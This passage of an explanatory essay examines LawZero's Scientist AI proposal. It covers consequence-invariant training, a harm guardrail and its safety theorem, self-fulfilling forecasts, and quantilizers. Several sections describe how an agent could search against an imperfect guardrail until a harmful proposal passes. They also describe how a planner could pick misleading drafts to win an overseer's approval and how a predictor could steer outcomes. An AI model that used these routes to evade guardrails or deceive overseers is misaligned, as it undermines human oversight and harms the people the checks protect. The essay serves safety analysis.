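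Consequence-invariant training on a fixed set of past records removes the incentive. Developers also can't use real-world results to choose which version to keep, because that kind of selection brought back long-term influence in Krueger and colleagues' game. They may add later observations to the data for a new training run. The new predictor would then learn from a world that the old one had influenced, so forecasts could drift over several runs even though no run rewarded drift.

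Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. Roughly, if the prior and the past give no reason to distinguish two possible futures, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing any probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes it the true probability. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. But if the predictor respects the symmetry between up and down, forecasting 75% at 5 means it must forecast 25% at −5, so it can't push the number towards 10 from both places. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

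This symmetry is a requirement on the training process rather than the trained predictor, because an imperfect predictor will always make some lopsided errors. The protection it offers depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. For instance, an overseer's approval and rejection of a safety report are hardly symmetrical.

The predictor sits inside a scaffold, ordinary code that decides which questions to put to it and what to release. Any agency in the system is supposed to be in this code, where people can inspect it. The scaffold includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a harm H would be with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

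logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p is the log-odds of p, the designers specify H, and α sets how much extra risk they accept.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold releases nothing. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

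### What does the safety theorem prove?

A network with random weights has no coherent goals, and the posterior that it is trained towards has none either. But training might produce something dangerous in between. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that

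P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose we draw a huge number of networks with random weights and sort them into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their forecasts are from the posterior. Some fraction of each band will be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training makes some networks in a band more likely and others less likely. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction.

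The theorem holds because, after training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands is too. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the theorem would give no useful limit on the risk.

The argument therefore depends on whether both factors are small. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, had already argued that agentic predictors are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. Their rarity alone doesn't show that training will avoid them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training is meant to find those. The theorem addresses this by comparing networks with similar losses and by including C_bad.

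Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to pass 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of networks made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

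Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors about people seem especially unlikely to be independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could lead a predictor to make thousands of these errors at once. If one network in 10,000 in some band had that belief, R_shell could be at least one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors hardly affect the loss, which is partly why they require training to include questions about harm.

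The definition of danger also depends on the posterior's estimate of harm. If the training records contain no evidence that flattery harms people, a predictor that lets all flattery through doesn't count as dangerous, even if the flattery harms users.

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. In practice, nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. Sampling is also hardest among accurate predictors, where it matters most, because a network with random weights almost never forecasts well.

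A simpler result doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But this doesn't establish that the posterior behind the guardrail is safe over a long series of answers. With α = 0.1, each answer can raise the odds of harm by up to about 10%. If 100 such increases compounded, a 1% risk would become more than 99%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and treat safety over a whole series as a separate assumption. This assumption is important for manipulation because manipulation can work through many small steps.

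The theorem covers only goals that arise within the predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, mistakes due to too little data or computing, questions designed to fool the system, and interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues describe what labelling the texts must achieve but provide no finished method for doing it. The guarantee also requires training from scratch, so it wouldn't cover an existing language model fine-tuned in this way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

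The theorem also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. Bengio and colleagues write that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

### Can someone search against an honest predictor?

The campaign manager could run the same search on an honest predictor as on Chiron, by asking how likely each of 10,000 messages is to make a wavering voter change sides. The guardrail might pass every answer, since a forecast about one message does little harm by itself. The guardrail checks for this harm only if H includes manipulating voters.

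Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI and want to restrict access. They are optimistic that a public version might be safe if users could ask only about facts and could not ask how agents would behave. The second limit would block the campaign manager's question, and it would come close to removing the model of humans from public use.

It would also block many useful questions. One of Fornasiere and colleagues' examples is whether a policy would decrease carbon emissions, which depends on how people respond to it. Another copy of Scientist AI would filter the questions, so a user could search for wordings that get past it. The limits also wouldn't apply to anyone with full access.

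LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail on other AI agents. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the estimate is too high. An agent that keeps revising its proposal until it passes is using the predictor to search for an action that will pass, just as a planner can use a predictor to search for the draft with the highest forecast approval.

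Suppose the guardrail passes one in 1,000 harmful proposals. If its errors are independent, an agent that keeps trying new versions of a harmful plan has an even chance of getting one through within 693 attempts.

The same guardrail does much better with an agent that isn't aiming at harm. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail passes 90% of the harmless ones, only about one in 900,000 of the actions it lets through will be harmful. How much a guardrail protects us therefore depends on how the agent comes up with its proposals as well as how often the guardrail makes mistakes.

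Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, especially if it had data on past rejections. He considers it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against a fully adversarial system, and proposes two remedies. First, the predictor can estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject any proposal it is unsure about. Second, developers can train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and stop the agent from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain.

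Rejecting uncertain cases should help, but a search can also find cases where the network is confidently wrong. Training the guardrail and the agent together requires one developer to control both. LawZero expects its guardrail to be used first by companies that add it to agents they have already trained, and in that case no single developer controls both.

### Who chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts?

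The scaffold also has to choose between forecasts when several would each come true if announced. In the bank example, 10% and 90% were both accurate once announced. Scientist AI's predictor would answer only conditional questions here, such as how likely a run would be if the system announced 90%, and the scaffold would then choose what to announce. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, and suggest preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

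A scaffold with that rule would announce 10% and help save the bank. Few people would object, but the system would still be choosing an outcome and using a forecast to bring it about.

Bengio's example in the interview is harder. If voters believe whatever a highly regarded AI forecasts about an election, it could predict that either candidate will win and be right. Predicted harm isn't a neutral way to choose between the two forecasts, because each side may think the other would do more harm. Withholding the forecast would leave the decision to the voters. The scaffold can do this, but it could also meet the requirement for explicit criteria without doing so. Whoever writes the criteria could therefore decide the election, although an audit would show how they did it.

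### What do critics say about Scientist AI?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay about the 2025 version of the proposal, argues that even a system that only answers questions could be dangerous. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, its answer could include building an AI agent to find the cure. In the 2026 design, the predictor returns only probabilities, and the guardrail checks each answer before releasing it. That check would help if the predictor gave the harm a high probability, but people could still ask about each step separately and then build the agent.

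The essay also objects that a system that can't act will be worse at science, because it's often impossible to tell causes from correlations by observation alone, and that AI developers who let their systems explore will stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do the exploring, for example by searching databases or running code. Bengio adds in the interview that the predictor could estimate how much an experiment would teach us, and could learn from records of other agents' actions and the results.

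If the records still don't show what causes what, the predictor's posterior should stay divided between the possible explanations. The objection therefore affects the predictor's usefulness more than its honesty. It also matters for safety, because a guardrail has to predict what an action would cause.

Another difficulty, which Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the SmartVault, is that a system's answers may not reflect the information it has learned. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem. Their training data separate claims from facts, so people can ask whether something is true instead of what a person would say about it. Another component, the Explainer, generates possible reasons in plain language, and the predictor must assign them consistent probabilities. But the network might still contain information that it can't express in words. Bengio and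 colleagues reply that using such information to do serious harm would require the same coordinated errors that they expect to be rare.

According to Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, critics also argue that the approach would be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, but a version that could match the leading models would cost billions.

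### Could the predictor become an agent and stay safe?

Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI is also the simplest, that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replied in 2026 that the same predictor can be made into a capable agent without losing its guarantees. A scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates. According to Bengio, mathematics similar to that for the predictor shows that such an agent has only an exponentially small chance of achieving a goal that is both harmful and difficult. By "difficult" he means that a network with random weights could achieve the goal only by extraordinary luck.

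The July paper leaves agents to later work, so this claim goes well beyond what the paper proves. LawZero describes agents as a subject of current research.

The guarantee would concern goals that nobody gave the agent, but manipulation can also come from the goal the user gave it. Suppose the user wants the overseer to approve a safety report. An honest draft has a 60% chance of approval and a 99% chance of doing no harm. A misleading draft has a 90% chance of approval and a 94% chance of doing no harm. If approval and harm are independent, the chance of winning approval without doing harm is 59% for the honest draft and 85% for the misleading one. An agent that simply maximised this chance would submit the misleading draft, even though every forecast was honest. A separate rule against any action with more than a 2% risk of harm would stop it, provided the predictor estimated the risk correctly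 and the designers counted misleading the overseer as a harm.

An honest predictor would also let the company give the planner a better goal, which is to find drafts that are likely to be accurate, given the test logs, rather than drafts the overseer is likely to approve. The planner would then gain nothing from exploiting the overseer's habits. This may be the best reason to want such a predictor. But a planner that searched hard enough would still find inaccurate drafts that the predictor rated as likely to be accurate.

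### Would a weaker search be safer?

The overseer's and the predictor's mistakes both do more damage when a planner searches harder, so Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting the search. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, here the drafts that the company's system would ordinarily write. It ranks the drafts by forecast and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the planner could write 1,000 drafts, keep the 100 with the highest forecasts and submit one of those at random.

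The method limits the risk from rare bad outputs even if nobody can recognise them. Narrowing the choice to a fraction q of the distribution can make any output at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any kind of bad output,

P(bad | quantilizer) ≤ P(bad | base distribution) / q.

With q = 0.1, something that happens once in a million ordinary drafts will happen at most once in 100,000.

The table shows what a quantilizer would submit in the earlier example, where flawed but convincing drafts had the highest forecasts and sound drafts had the next highest. The first row is the original mix of drafts.

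| Top fraction q | Flawed but convincing | Sound | Poor | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1% | 9% | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

With q = 0.1, 10% of the reports the quantilizer submits are flawed but convincing, compared with 63% for the best of 100 drafts. The rest are sound in both cases. The quantilizer's approval rate is lower, though, at 82% instead of 90%, so a company that tracked only approvals would think it was worse.

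Comparing fewer drafts doesn't work as well. Choosing the best of n drafts makes a bad draft at most n times as likely, so choosing the best of 10 has the same tenfold limit as q = 0.1. It also produces flawed but convincing reports about 10% of the time, but 35% of its reports are poor because a batch of ten often contains nothing better.

But the example makes the quantilizer look better than it is, because the top 10% contains every sound draft and no poor ones. A company wouldn't know where to set q. At 0.5, most of its reports would be poor, and at 0.01, all of them would be flawed but convincing.

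A quantilizer also loses most of the benefit of search when the best outputs are very rare. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is outstanding and has the highest forecast of all. Taking the best of 10,000 drafts finds such a draft 63% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 submits one only once in 1,000 attempts. The method is therefore better suited to writing routine reports than to discovering a new drug. A competitor that searched harder would also get higher approval rates, at least until the flaws in its reports were discovered.

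The guarantee depends on the base distribution too. Careful staff might rarely write reports that are flawed but convincing. But Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, and a company might well use such a model to write its drafts. If 10% of these drafts were flawed but convincing, and they had the highest forecasts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would submit only flawed drafts.

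The limit applies to each choice separately. A company that submitted a report every week with q = 0.1 would have a 99.6% chance of submitting at least one flawed but convincing report in a year, compared with 41% if it picked ordinary drafts at random. People can also undo the protection by running the quantilizer repeatedly and keeping the draft with the highest forecast. An employee who did this with 100 runs would almost certainly choose a flawed but convincing draft.
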